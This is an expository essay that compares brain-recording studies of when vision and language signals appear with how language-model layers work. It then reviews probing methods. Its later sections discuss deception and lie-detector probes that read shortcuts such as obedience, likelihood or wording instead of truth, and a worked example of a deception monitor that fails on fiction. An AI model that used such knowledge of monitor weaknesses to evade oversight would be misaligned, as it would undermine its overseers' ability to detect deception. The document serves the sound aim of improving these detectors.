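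Some signals appear even earlier. When people saw two scenes side by side and had to look at the one with an animal, their eyes could start moving toward it after only 120 ms. VanRullen infers that the brain must have located that scene by about 100 ms. But simple visual differences between the scenes could have guided some of the fastest eye movements.

VanRullen regards such speed as evidence *for* a feedforward hierarchy. Visual information passes through up to ten steps between the retina and the areas that respond to categories. Ten steps would take 100 ms at 10 ms each, which is fast enough for the 150 ms signal, but 200 ms at 20 ms each. The hierarchical account can therefore be right only if processing runs near its maximum speed, when most neurons have time to fire just once. VanRullen and colleagues built a four-layer simulation that detected faces in ordinary photographs, with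 each neuron firing at most once and the order of firing carrying the information.

They also showed people a target, the letter P, for 26 ms, then replaced it with a B or R for another 26 ms. People consciously saw only the second letter and had been told not to respond to it. Yet for roughly the first 25 ms in which correct responses occurred, they responded as often as if the P had appeared alone. The fastest responses must have depended only on the first 26 ms of input, as expected if the second letter's signal followed the first's through a chain of stages without catching up. VanRullen thinks that becoming aware of a scene takes about another 100 ms and probably does require feedback.

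Early signals are therefore evidence against slow processing, but not against processing in order. It also matters what the signal reflects, as an experiment on language shows. Fallon and Pylkkänen (2024), in *Language at a glance*, flashed three words at once for 300 ms while recording MEG from 36 people, whose only task was to say whether the next three words matched the first three. The table shows which word strings produced more activity in the left temporal lobe than lists of nouns such as "hearts lungs livers".

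| Words | Type | More activity than a list? |
|---|---|---|
| nurses clean wounds | Ordinary sentence | Yes, from 127 to 214 ms |
| nurses cleans wounds | Grammatical error | Yes, from 149 to 193 ms |
| wounds clean nurses | Implausible meaning | Yes, from 120 to 167 ms |
| wounds nurses clean | Relative clause | No |
| Error and implausible meaning together | Two problems | No |

The relative clause contains the same three words as the ordinary sentence, so a verb alone isn't enough to produce the early signal. The signal also doesn't require a plausible meaning. Fallon and Pylkkänen conclude that the brain first detects a rough sentence structure, perhaps from cues in the forms of the words. The experiment doesn't show that the brain understands sentences in 130 ms.

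The timing is uncertain. The three positive results have p-values between 0.023 and 0.05, close to the usual threshold. In other MEG recordings of sentences shown all at once, responses to grammatical and ungrammatical strings first differed at about 320 ms, in frontal cortex.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Early Top-Down Modulation in Visual Word Form Processing*, claim to have found an early brain signal that reflects more than a word's form. They recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 33 adults who were deciding whether Chinese characters were real words. Pseudowords were invented characters with their parts in the usual positions, as in real words, while nonwords had parts in unusual positions. The difference between responses to pseudowords and nonwords measures the processing of word form, and the difference between responses to real words and pseudowords measures the processing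 of lexical information, such as sound and meaning.

Liu and colleagues report form effects from 50 ms and lexical effects from 100 ms. But they averaged activity over 100 ms windows, so "from 100 ms" refers to the window from 100 to 200 ms. A lexical effect that began at 170 ms could have produced the same result.

The early lexical effect is in the postcentral gyrus, which mainly processes touch. It occurred in exactly the same time windows as a form effect there, while responses to real words and nonwords did not differ. They should have differed if activity there reflected whether a string is a real word. Only the pseudowords produced a different response, and they were also the hardest to judge. People took 883 ms to reject them but about 783 ms to respond to real words or nonwords. The effect may therefore reflect difficulty more than lexical information. Liu and colleagues adjusted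 for each patient's speed and accuracy, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. They suggest that unfamiliar nonwords place a greater load on working memory.

The location is also hard to reconcile with other recordings. Woolnough, Donos and colleagues found that the middle of the fusiform gyrus was the first region to distinguish real words from invented ones (*Spatiotemporal dynamics of orthographic and lexical processing in the ventral visual pathway*). Liu and colleagues found a form effect in the fusiform gyrus but no lexical effect. Differences in language and task may explain the discrepancy, but the evidence for lexical processing at 100 ms is weak.

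### Face areas that start together

The best evidence for concurrent activity comes from *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, an unusually large implanted-electrode study of 140 patients. The patients saw six photographs per second. Every fifth one was a face, and the others were objects such as guitars, dogs and chairs. Brain activity that repeated six times per second was a response to images in general, while activity that repeated 1.2 times per second was specific to faces.

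This gives a simple measure of selectivity. If F is the strength of the face-specific response and G the strength of the general one, then

selectivity = F / (F + G)

A value of 1 means the tissue responds only to faces. The study found 441 sites that responded more strongly to faces than to objects, most of them in three regions. The onsets below come from one of the paper's four methods, which defines onset as the first moment when the signal clearly exceeds its earlier level.

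| Region | Onset (95% interval) | End of response | Selectivity | Sites that respond only to faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital (back) | 110 ms (79–134) | 375 ms | 0.72 | 18% |
| Posterior temporal (middle) | 95 ms (65–118) | 487 ms | 0.88 | 26% |
| Anterior temporal (front) | 100 ms (73–132) | 535 ms | 0.88 | 51% |

In a strict hierarchy, responses should become more specific to faces from back to front, and they do. In the most anterior part of the pathway, about 80% of the face-selective sites don't respond to objects at all. Regions further forward should also start responding later, but this prediction seems to fail, because the middle and front regions start as early as the back one.

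Latency estimates depend on the method, so the paper repeats the analysis with three other methods. One detects a sudden steepening of the signal, another fits two straight lines and takes the point where they meet, and the last marks when the signal reaches 20% of its peak. Median onsets ranged from 95 to 130 ms across all methods and regions. Within any one method, the regions differed by at most 15 ms, and their order was not consistent.

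The absolute times are less certain. The photographs faded in gradually, so the paper moved the assumed start of each face by 33 ms, and its signal processing makes onsets look about 5 to 10 ms too early. An error in either correction would shift all regions together, so it could undermine the claim that the signals are early but would hardly affect the claim that they are concurrent.

Reviewers of the first version of *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* raised the more basic problem that it treated the absence of a significant difference as evidence that the regions start together. A study with noisy measurements can easily miss a real difference. One reviewer also objected that the analysis ignored the fact that each patient contributes several sites and each site many trials. Another wanted a control showing that the method could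 detect a known delay between areas.

The revised paper adds equivalence tests, which ask whether a difference is small enough to ignore. One has to decide beforehand how small that is. The paper allows for noise between people and for the time that a signal needs to travel further forward. For the back and middle regions, the distance is up to 54 mm and the assumed speed is 3.5 metres per second, or 3.5 mm per millisecond. With the method used in the table, the noise allowance is 12 ms, so the back region may lead by as much as

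54 / 3.5 + 12 ≈ 27 ms

and may lag by as much as 12 ms. The analysis then resamples patients, sites within patients and trials within sites 2,000 times, and counts how often the difference falls inside these limits. For each pair of regions, the median over the four methods was about 85%.

The paper also calculates Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour equivalence over a difference. By convention, values above 3 count as moderate support, and ten of the twelve comparisons exceed that threshold. The other two both use the method in the table, with values of 0.9 between the back and middle regions and 2.3 between the back and front. The text mentions only the first. These two results give little support to the hierarchy, because in both cases the back region started *later* than the region in front of it.

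The equivalence limits are a bigger weakness than the two failures. A strict hierarchy predicts a delay of at least 10 to 30 ms per level, but the test counts a lead of up to 27 ms as equivalent. A chain with one 20 ms step between the back and middle regions would therefore pass. The test provides more useful evidence against slower chains, such as those with 50 ms between stages that some theories of face recognition propose. The tests were also added after the first results were public, although the reviewer had asked for limits registered in advance.

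Comparisons within the same patients fit the hierarchy better. Nineteen patients had face-selective sites in both the middle and front regions, and nine had them in both the back and front regions. The front region typically started responding 17 ms after the middle one and 19 ms after the back one. These differences were not statistically significant, but the samples are small. A fast chain would produce delays of about this size. A direct connection from early visual cortex would too, since a signal needs about 24 ms to travel the 83 mm from the back region to the front, so onset times alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

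Other evidence favours direct connections. In a chain, an unusually strong response in the back region should soon be followed by an unusually strong one further forward. The paper instead found that, from about 100 ms onwards, trial-to-trial variations in different areas were most closely related with no time lag, which suggests a shared input. It also cites studies of people with damage to the face area in the occipital lobe who still have face-selective activity in the fusiform gyrus. If the occipital area were a necessary step, that activity should have disappeared. In response to the reviewer's request for a control, the revised paper reports that a slower type of brain signal starts up to 40 ms earlier in early visual cortex than in the areas just in front of it, so recordings of this kind can reveal a delay.

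Image statistics are less likely to explain this result than those of many other studies, because the faces varied in size, viewpoint, lighting and background, and no single simple cue should have separated them from the objects. But a response to faces in general isn't a response to meaning. It doesn't distinguish a friend from a stranger. Other categories may not produce such an early response either, since people have far more practice with faces than with guitars. The brain could therefore respond selectively to faces at 100 ms and still represent concepts only after 150 ms.

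Concurrent activity isn't evidence of feedback either. The paper proposes that the first pass goes in one direction but doesn't form a chain, because early visual cortex sends signals to face-selective areas all along the pathway at once. In this proposal, the areas then exchange signals for a few hundred milliseconds, but fast recognition of a clear face doesn't need help from frontal or parietal cortex.

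### Signals that travel back

Price and Devlin (2011), in *The Interactive Account of ventral occipitotemporal contributions to reading*, propose a well-known theory in which the ventral pathway normally combines visual input with automatic predictions from higher areas, based on experience with sounds and meanings. A strict hierarchy would not allow this feedback.

Liu and colleagues looked for feedback signals with Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area improves forecasts of current activity in another. They report signals from frontal, parietal and other areas to visual word areas within the first 150 ms. If this is right, feedback arrives early enough to influence recognition of a word's form.

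The evidence is slight, however. The method needs patients with electrodes in both areas, and each pair of areas had between one and nine such patients. Liu and colleagues accepted a connection if it was significant in more than half of them, so two of the three patients were enough for the link from the inferior frontal gyrus to the fusiform gyrus. They also calculated each value over a 200 ms window, which is longer than the period the claim is about.

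A more general weakness of Granger causality is that a shared input can look like influence between two areas. Suppose early visual cortex sends the same signal to a frontal area, where it arrives at 100 ms, and to a temporal area, where it arrives at 120 ms. Past activity in the frontal area will then help to forecast activity in the temporal area, even though neither influences the other.

There is better evidence for later feedback. Von Seth and colleagues split the MEG sensors into a front and a back group and tested whether earlier patterns in one group explained content in the other. They found forward flow for every layer of the vision network and for semantic features, but backward flow only for the top layer and semantic features. The top layer's backward flow lasted from about 250 to 400 ms. In a separate analysis that estimated where in the brain the signals came from, they found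 that frontal areas sent semantic information back to ventral temporal areas from roughly 250 to 500 ms.

Murphy, Woolnough and colleagues (2026), in *Frontotemporal network interactions causally support rapid concreteness judgments during reading*, used a task that is clearly about meaning. Nineteen patients with implanted electrodes read single words and decided whether each referred to something they could perceive directly, such as a table, or something abstract, such as justice. Activity first differed between concrete and abstract words at about 250 ms, in the middle of the fusiform gyrus and a neighbouring area. The difference appeared in frontal areas from about 400 ms, and in an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet at about 500 ms.

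Between 200 and 500 ms, the net flow of information was mainly from the fusiform gyrus to the side of the temporal lobe and on to frontal cortex, although one frontal area already sent signals back. Between 500 and 800 ms, the net flow was mainly from frontal to ventral temporal cortex. People typically pressed the button after 930 to 990 ms, so the backward flow came before the response. The pattern looks like an ordered first pass followed by feedback.

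Measures of information flow are based on correlations, so Murphy and colleagues also electrically stimulated some of these areas in five patients. Accuracy fell when they stimulated either ventral temporal or frontal sites, and the frontal effect was larger for concrete words. This is good evidence that the task depends on both regions, but it doesn't show what each contributes. Stimulation at every site also disrupted reading in general, and they acknowledge that it may have affected connected areas or general decision-making. Because they stimulated throughout each trial, the results can't show when each area was needed or which way signals flowed.

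A similar sequence appears when people name things they see or hear. *Whole-Brain Millisecond-Scale Effective Connectivity Atlas of Auditory and Visual Naming* (2025) maps information flow across more than 9,500 recording sites in 127 patients. The flow began in the auditory or visual cortex, depending on the stimulus, then spread to higher areas and later went in both directions.

A single fast sweep may well be enough to decide whether a photograph contains an animal, and of these studies, only Liu and colleagues report feedback in the first 150 ms. But the signals most clearly related to meaning, such as concreteness and shared semantic features, appear at around 250 ms. By then, or soon after, information is flowing in both directions.

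## What the brain findings can say about model layers

Research on the visual system helped inspire the layered design of neural networks. If the brain recordings show that even the visual system doesn't build meaning in strict stages, then by analogy language models may not either, in which case it would be a mistake to look for a concept at one layer.

This argument needs a premise about what a layer corresponds to in the brain. If a layer corresponds to a brain area, with early layers doing the work of early visual cortex and late layers the work of areas further forward, then the concurrent onsets in *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* would suggest that several layers can compute a concept independently. But a layer might instead correspond to a moment, with early layers resembling the brain's first response to a word and late layers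 its response a few hundred milliseconds later. In that case the onsets have no bearing on layers, because areas that become active at the same moment would all correspond to the same layer.

### Layers as moments

The best evidence on timing comes from Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*. Nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes listened to a 30-minute story of about 5,000 words. The researchers gave the same story to GPT-2 XL and recorded a vector for each word at all 48 layers. For every electrode and layer, they trained linear models to predict the brain signal from the vector, at times from two seconds before the start of the word to two seconds after. They then correlated the time at which each layer predicted the signal best with the layer's depth, using the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly.

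| Region | Electrodes | Correlation between depth and best time |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

In three of the four regions, deeper layers matched later activity. Llama 2 gave similar results. The region near auditory cortex showed no clear relation between layer depth and timing, although GPT-2 XL's middle layers predicted its activity especially well. This fits poorly with the idea that layers correspond to brain areas, since an early area should then match early layers best. But GPT-2 XL receives text rather than sound, so it may have no good counterpart to early auditory processing.

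The correlations are high, but their tiny p-values probably overstate the evidence because the main tests treat the 48 layers as independent data points. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors and would tend to peak at similar times anyway. A further analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients still found a significant effect of depth.

The order may also have a simpler explanation. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) points out that in a model that reads from left to right, information about the current word fades with depth while information about the next word builds up. A listener hears the next word later, so deep layers could match later brain activity even if the model and the brain shared no processing stages.

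Goldstein and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by blending the vectors of the first and last layers in different proportions to make 10,000 sets of artificial layers. The real layers followed the brain's timing significantly better than the artificial ones. This rules out a simple linear blend of two words, but the layers could still change from one word to the next in a nonlinear way.

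### One place, many moments

As with the scalp recordings, the order of the stages in time doesn't show that each one happens in a different part of the brain. The correlation of 0.85 comes from a single region, where the same tissue could match layer 5 soon after a word begins and layer 45 later.

The stages might still occupy separate spots within the region. Goldstein and colleagues tested this by comparing two parts of the inferior frontal gyrus, and found average best times of 155 and 152 ms. The Bayes factor of 6 is moderate evidence that the two parts don't differ. The researchers had no electrodes in a third part, and the comparison can't exclude separate stages on a finer scale.

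Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a language area may work more like a recurrent network, which applies the same connections repeatedly, much as a looped language model reuses its layers. In such a system, when a concept is represented is a different question from where it is represented. A researcher could find the concept at a particular moment, but damage to the tissue would affect every moment at which the system uses that tissue. Goldstein and colleagues also consider that signals exchanged with other areas may produce the sequence of activity, and their recordings don't establish which explanation is correct.

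*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 22 models, using MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. For nine of the models, the researchers averaged the best times at nine depths, and these averages had a correlation of 0.99 with depth. GPT-2 XL had the lowest individual correlation, again 0.85. The order also appeared in Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which aren't standard transformers, so it doesn't depend on the standard transformer architecture.

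The correlation between layer depth and the timing of brain responses depends on the text a model receives. In Llama-3.2 3B, it rose from a non-significant 0.19 when the model received each word without context to 0.93 when it received 1,000 words, even though the layers were the same. A layer's position therefore isn't enough to tie it to a particular moment in the brain.

Raugel and colleagues found a much weaker order in BERT and the related model RoBERTa, even though these models predicted brain activity about as well overall. The best-known evidence for a linguistic pipeline comes from BERT, so agreement with the brain's timing is a poor test of whether a model has one. The result also fits the simpler explanation above, since neither model learns by predicting the next word. Raugel and colleagues did find the order for both predictable and surprising words, but that comparison concerns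 how predictable the current word was, not how much information a layer contains about the next word.

### Layers as areas

The idea that model layers correspond to brain areas comes mainly from research on vision. In object-recognition networks, early layers best predict activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and deep layers best predict activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, much further along the pathway. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes the usual inference from this, that visual areas differ because each computes a longer chain of steps than the one before.

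The order of brain areas and the order of model layers often match only loosely. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026), the correlation between an area's distance from V1 and the layer of the vision model DINOv3 that best predicted its responses was 0.35, so distance accounts for about 12% of the variation in the best layer. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared vision and language models with brain responses to the same scenes, and found a gradient from shallow to deep layers across the cortex only for the vision models.

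*Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) criticizes such matches for resting on correlation. Sexton and Love argue that if a brain area does the same job as a layer, its activity should be able to replace the layer's activations. Their method resembles activation patching, but uses brain recordings instead of activations from another run.

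They used VGG-16, an image classifier. For each brain area and layer, they learned a linear map W from the recordings to the layer's activations. They then took a recording r made while someone looked at a new image, translated it with W, inserted the result at that layer and ran only the layers above it. If g stands for those remaining layers, then

network's answer = g(W r)

The network never received the new image, so its answer depended on the recording. Sexton and Love tried this with two sets of human fMRI data and with recordings from neurons in two macaque monkeys. In all three datasets, every area, even V1, worked best when they inserted its activity into a late layer. But an ordinary correlational analysis of the same monkey data gave the familiar pattern, with early areas matching early layers.

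They attribute the difference to feedback. Most activity in an early area may reflect simple visual features, while a small part carries category information that returns from IT cortex. Correlation would mostly pick up the activity reflecting simple features, and the classifier would mostly respond to the category information. To support this, they report that activity in V4, an intermediate area, at first helped to predict later activity in IT, whereas category information at first flowed from IT to V4. But they inferred the direction from Granger causality, which can give misleading results when two areas share an input. Suitable answers could also be decoded from both areas starting at about the same time, around 70 ms after the image appeared.

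Sexton and Love report two results that count against the objection that early layers are just harder to imitate. The objection is that these layers contain a lot of detail, and errors there might grow in later layers. When Sexton and Love used simplified image data instead of brain recordings, the earliest layers worked best, so the method can favour an early layer. When they added noise to the network's activations, later layers reduced it.

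These controls show that early layers are usable with good enough data, but fMRI data may not be good enough. V1 could compute exactly what an early layer computes and still fail the test because the scanner blurs the detail, whereas a rough indication of the category might be enough at a late layer. The experiment is good evidence that early areas contain category information, but weaker evidence that those areas don't resemble early layers.

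A loose match between model layers and brain areas may also be partly due to the kind of map used to compare them. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) argue that linear maps may be too flexible to distinguish one mechanism from another. They propose using the strictest kind of map that still translates accurately between individuals of the same species, and applying it in both directions. They first tried this on artificial networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. A map that accounted for the networks' nonlinear activation function was more accurate than a purely linear one and better at telling layers apart. In mouse and human recordings, they found maps that aligned the same area across individuals and still separated different areas.

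### An order that the network supplies

A good match wouldn't prove that the brain works in series either. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain data instead of on object recognition. The fMRI data came from eight people who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. One network used a single stack of layers to predict activity in visual areas V1 to V4 together. Another had a separate branch for each area, with nothing shared between branches.

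The single stack and the separate branches were about equally accurate in V1 to V3, and the separate branches did better for 68% of the measured points in V4. But the two networks used depth very differently. In the single stack, the part of the prediction that only the lower half of the layers could provide fell from about 60% in V1 to about 30% in V4. In the separate branches, it was about 75% in V1 to V3 and over 90% in V4, so predicting V4 didn't require a longer chain of steps.

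St-Yves and colleagues also tested whether a network trained on a later area contains what is needed to predict an earlier one, while a network trained on the earlier area lacks what is needed to predict the later one. On their scale, 1 means this kind of strict hierarchy and 0 means none. The single stack scored 0.9 and the separate branches scored 0.3. In both networks, the part of the image that influenced each point still grew from V1 to V4. So "hierarchy" can describe several properties, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another.

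This doesn't mean that the brain has four independent branches. St-Yves and colleagues note that removing the network's V1 branch would leave the others intact, whereas removing V1 from a brain would silence activity in V2 to V4. The best networks explained at most 78% of the explainable variation in an area, so the data may contain a hierarchy that neither network captured. Their result is about what we can infer about brains from networks, since a single stack of layers can impose an order on its predictions even when accurate prediction doesn't need one.

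### The shallow brain hypothesis

Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023), in *How deep is the brain?*, question the hierarchy on anatomical grounds. Every cortical area, early or late, exchanges signals directly with structures beneath the cortex, such as the thalamus. Many areas can also influence movement without first passing their results to higher areas. For example, V1, a parietal area and a frontal area all send output in parallel to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes.

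Suzuki and colleagues' shallow brain hypothesis is that a fast, parallel system works alongside the brain's hierarchy and combines simple and abstract features below the cortex. The hypothesis is compatible with later areas representing more abstract features, and it leaves a role for slow, hierarchical processing, particularly in learning. They also predict that when simple and abstract features favour different actions, the brain resolves the conflict below the cortex rather than in it.

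The anatomy is much better established than the theory. Lee, Baracco and colleagues (2026), two of whom proposed the theory, acknowledge in *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks* that nobody has yet proved it experimentally or computationally. They built a model with a deep cortical route and a short subcortical one, then gave it a task in which it had to look either towards the brighter of two squares or away from it. The model took an average of 189 ms to look towards the brighter square and 241 ms to look away, close to the 179 and 231 ms measured in monkeys. But the researchers had designed the cortical route to switch off the short one whenever the model had to look away, so the slower response partly follows from the design. The model shows that such an arrangement could work, but not that the brain uses it.

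Suzuki and colleagues contrast the brain with conventional deep networks, in which only the top layer provides the output. Transformers are closer to a shallow brain than this contrast suggests, because the residual stream can carry an early layer's contribution to the output without any later layer processing it.

### Where the architectures differ

The shortcuts in a transformer also matter for the comparison with vision. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) compared 29 image networks with the visual cortex and found that networks that recognised images better tended to match its hierarchy less well. Experiments with different network designs suggested that a single path through the layers was important for a good match, whereas the residual stream gives a transformer many paths.

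| | Cortex | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Areas can work at the same time | Layer 12 can't start before layer 11 has finished |
| Shortcuts | Links between distant areas and through structures below the cortex | The residual stream |
| Feedback | Later areas send signals back to earlier ones | None within one token's pass |
| Repeated use | An area stays active for hundreds of milliseconds | Each layer runs once per token |

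Layers in a transformer run one after another, so they can't start together as the face areas seem to. The closest equivalent would be several layers that each compute something from the same earlier content without using one another's results, so their order wouldn't matter. Researchers can't detect this from timing, so they have to intervene on the layers.

Attention lets later tokens use information from earlier ones, but it never carries information from deeper layers back to shallower ones. Attention in layer 12, for example, reads the earlier tokens' vectors as they were after layer 11. If layer 20 detects at token 49 that a sentence is sarcastic, layer 21 is the first layer that can use that result at token 50.

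As with the two-hop questions, the exception is text the model writes itself, which even the first layers can use. A concept may therefore be readable at a shallower layer in a model's written reasoning than in the prompt that led to it.

Transformers are more strictly ordered than the cortex in one respect, because later layers can't send information back to earlier ones within a forward pass. V1 may contain category information because IT cortex sent it back. If a probe reads a category at layer 2 of a transformer, the information must come from the text and the first two layers. Feedback in the brain is therefore no reason to expect a transformer's shallow layers to contain results computed in its deep ones.

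### Tests worth borrowing

A rise in abstraction doesn't prove a chain of stages, in brains or in models. The face study measured when a signal appeared separately from how selective it was, and researchers can do much the same for a model by measuring depth instead of time.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a monitor for deception uses one direction in the residual stream, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at every layer. Let G be how much more strongly the direction responds to fiction than to plain, honest statements, and let F be the additional response to deception. The selectivity formula from the face study, F / (F + G), then gives the fraction of the response that is specific to deception.

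| Layer | G | F | Selectivity | Accuracy, deception against plain statements | False alarms on fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 98% | 84% |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 98% | 16% |

The total gap between deception and plain statements is 4 at both layers, so a threshold halfway between them is equally accurate at either layer. A layer sweep that used only those two kinds of text would score the layers equally, but the monitor at layer 8 would flag most fiction as deception. To find the problem, the researcher needs examples that resemble the concept without being instances of it, and a record of the first layer where the probe beats a baseline that uses the words alone.

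Researchers studying models could also use Goldstein and colleagues' artificial layers. If some property changes steadily with depth, they can blend the first and last layers' vectors and repeat the measurement. If the blends give the same curve, the middle layers may only be moving gradually from the input to the output. Researchers can also use equivalence tests to check whether two concepts appear at the same depth, but they should first decide how many layers apart the concepts could be and still count as equal.

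The brain findings don't predict which layer holds a concept. Even for a single brain region, the layer that best predicts activity varies between studies. For the inferior frontal gyrus, Goldstein and colleagues found that layer 22 of 48 worked best in GPT-2 XL, while *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026) reports the best match in the deepest layers of a 36-layer model that also handles sound and video. Both results concern how well a layer's activations as a whole predict a brain signal, so a researcher looking for deception in a new model couldn't use either to choose a layer.

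## Whether the layer a probe reads best is the layer the model uses

To detect deception in a new model, researchers usually train a probe at every layer and plot its accuracy against depth. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes a typical method, which uses pairs of nearly identical texts that differ in the concept. At each layer, the researcher averages the residual stream over all the tokens of each text and fits a linear probe to the averages. The paper summarises the accuracy curve by its peak, the first layer to reach 60%, and the share of layers that reach 60%. In one test, on moral judgements that depend on how words combine, the probe's accuracy must also be at least 10 percentage points higher than that of a classifier based only on which words occur.

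A high point on such a curve doesn't show that the model uses the concept there. The probe may have learned the labelling task itself, or it may be reading something that usually accompanies the concept. It may also be reading the concept correctly at a point where the model has no further use for it. (Picking the peak on test data inflates its score too, but held-out data can fix that.)

### When the probe does the work

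Suppose a probe has to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A flexible probe can get most words right by recognising the word and looking up a tag that it memorised in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of this goes on. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag for all its occurrences, so "run" might always count as a preposition. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. They then defined

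selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers instead of transformer layers. On layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2% with the real tags and 71.2% with the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. This second probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it could learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

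Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. These are the linear probe's results, with an untrained network for comparison:

| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes are more accurate on layer 1 and generally more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that because layer 1 is closer to the input, a probe can more easily identify the word there and rely on its identity. They describe layer 2 as more selective throughout, but their simplest probe for grammatical links between words had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

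*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has one fixed tag in the control task, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where the measure seemed to give the wrong result. Its method, which uses a learned prompt to make a language model do the labelling, scored 74.5% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

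Random labels are probably most useful when researchers design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trains control probes on real labels shuffled among activations from the same position. Performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen.

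High selectivity is evidence that a probe isn't just memorising, but the probe can still be reading a real feature of the text other than the target property. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes that property.

### When the probe reads something else

The clearest example comes from models that control robots. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) trained probes to detect instructions that would lead a robot to do harm. When the search could choose any layer, it chose a position at or near the input in both models. In one model, it chose the token vectors in four of five data splits, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. No layer had run at that point, so the probe must have been reading the wording of the instructions.

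In response, the paper excluded the first quarter of the layers. In the same robot model, the search then picked layers 22, 15, 11, 24 and 21 in the five splits. This cut-off is crude because information about the wording can stay in the residual stream well past those layers.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes probes that did well on their original task but failed on negated statements. The researchers trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones, and they were almost perfect at every layer from 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes trained on the same data in the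 middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

A probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way, getting every plain statement right and every negated one wrong. Poulis and colleagues measured the change by comparing two directions, one that separates true from false regardless of "not" and one that reverses when "not" appears. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and the general direction dominated in the middle layers.

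The confusion also occurs beyond early layers and simple sentences. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes from earlier research on three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote examples in which a probe that relied on a likely shortcut instead of truth would give the wrong result. In one test, the instructions ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the model answers either "(13)", which is true but breaks the instructions, or "[11]", which is false but follows the requested format. Other tests made the false answer the more likely one, or had the model play a character who privately believes it.

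All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. Many tracked obedience or likelihood instead of truth. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on data that included true answers conflicting with the instructions, and it passed all three tests. That probe was also linear, so the earlier failures probably came more from the training data than from the type of probe.

### When the model has no use for what the probe reads

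Even a probe that reads the right concept may be reading it where it no longer affects anything. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to test this by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They train a linear probe for the concept, remove from the activations every direction that the probe uses, then train a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. If W is the matrix of one of these probes and P the projection that removes its directions, then

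W P x = 0 for every activation x

Removing anything from an activation may do damage, so they compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

The table shows what happened when they did this to BERT's final layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, because the words it had to predict were in its input.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | After removing random directions |
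|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

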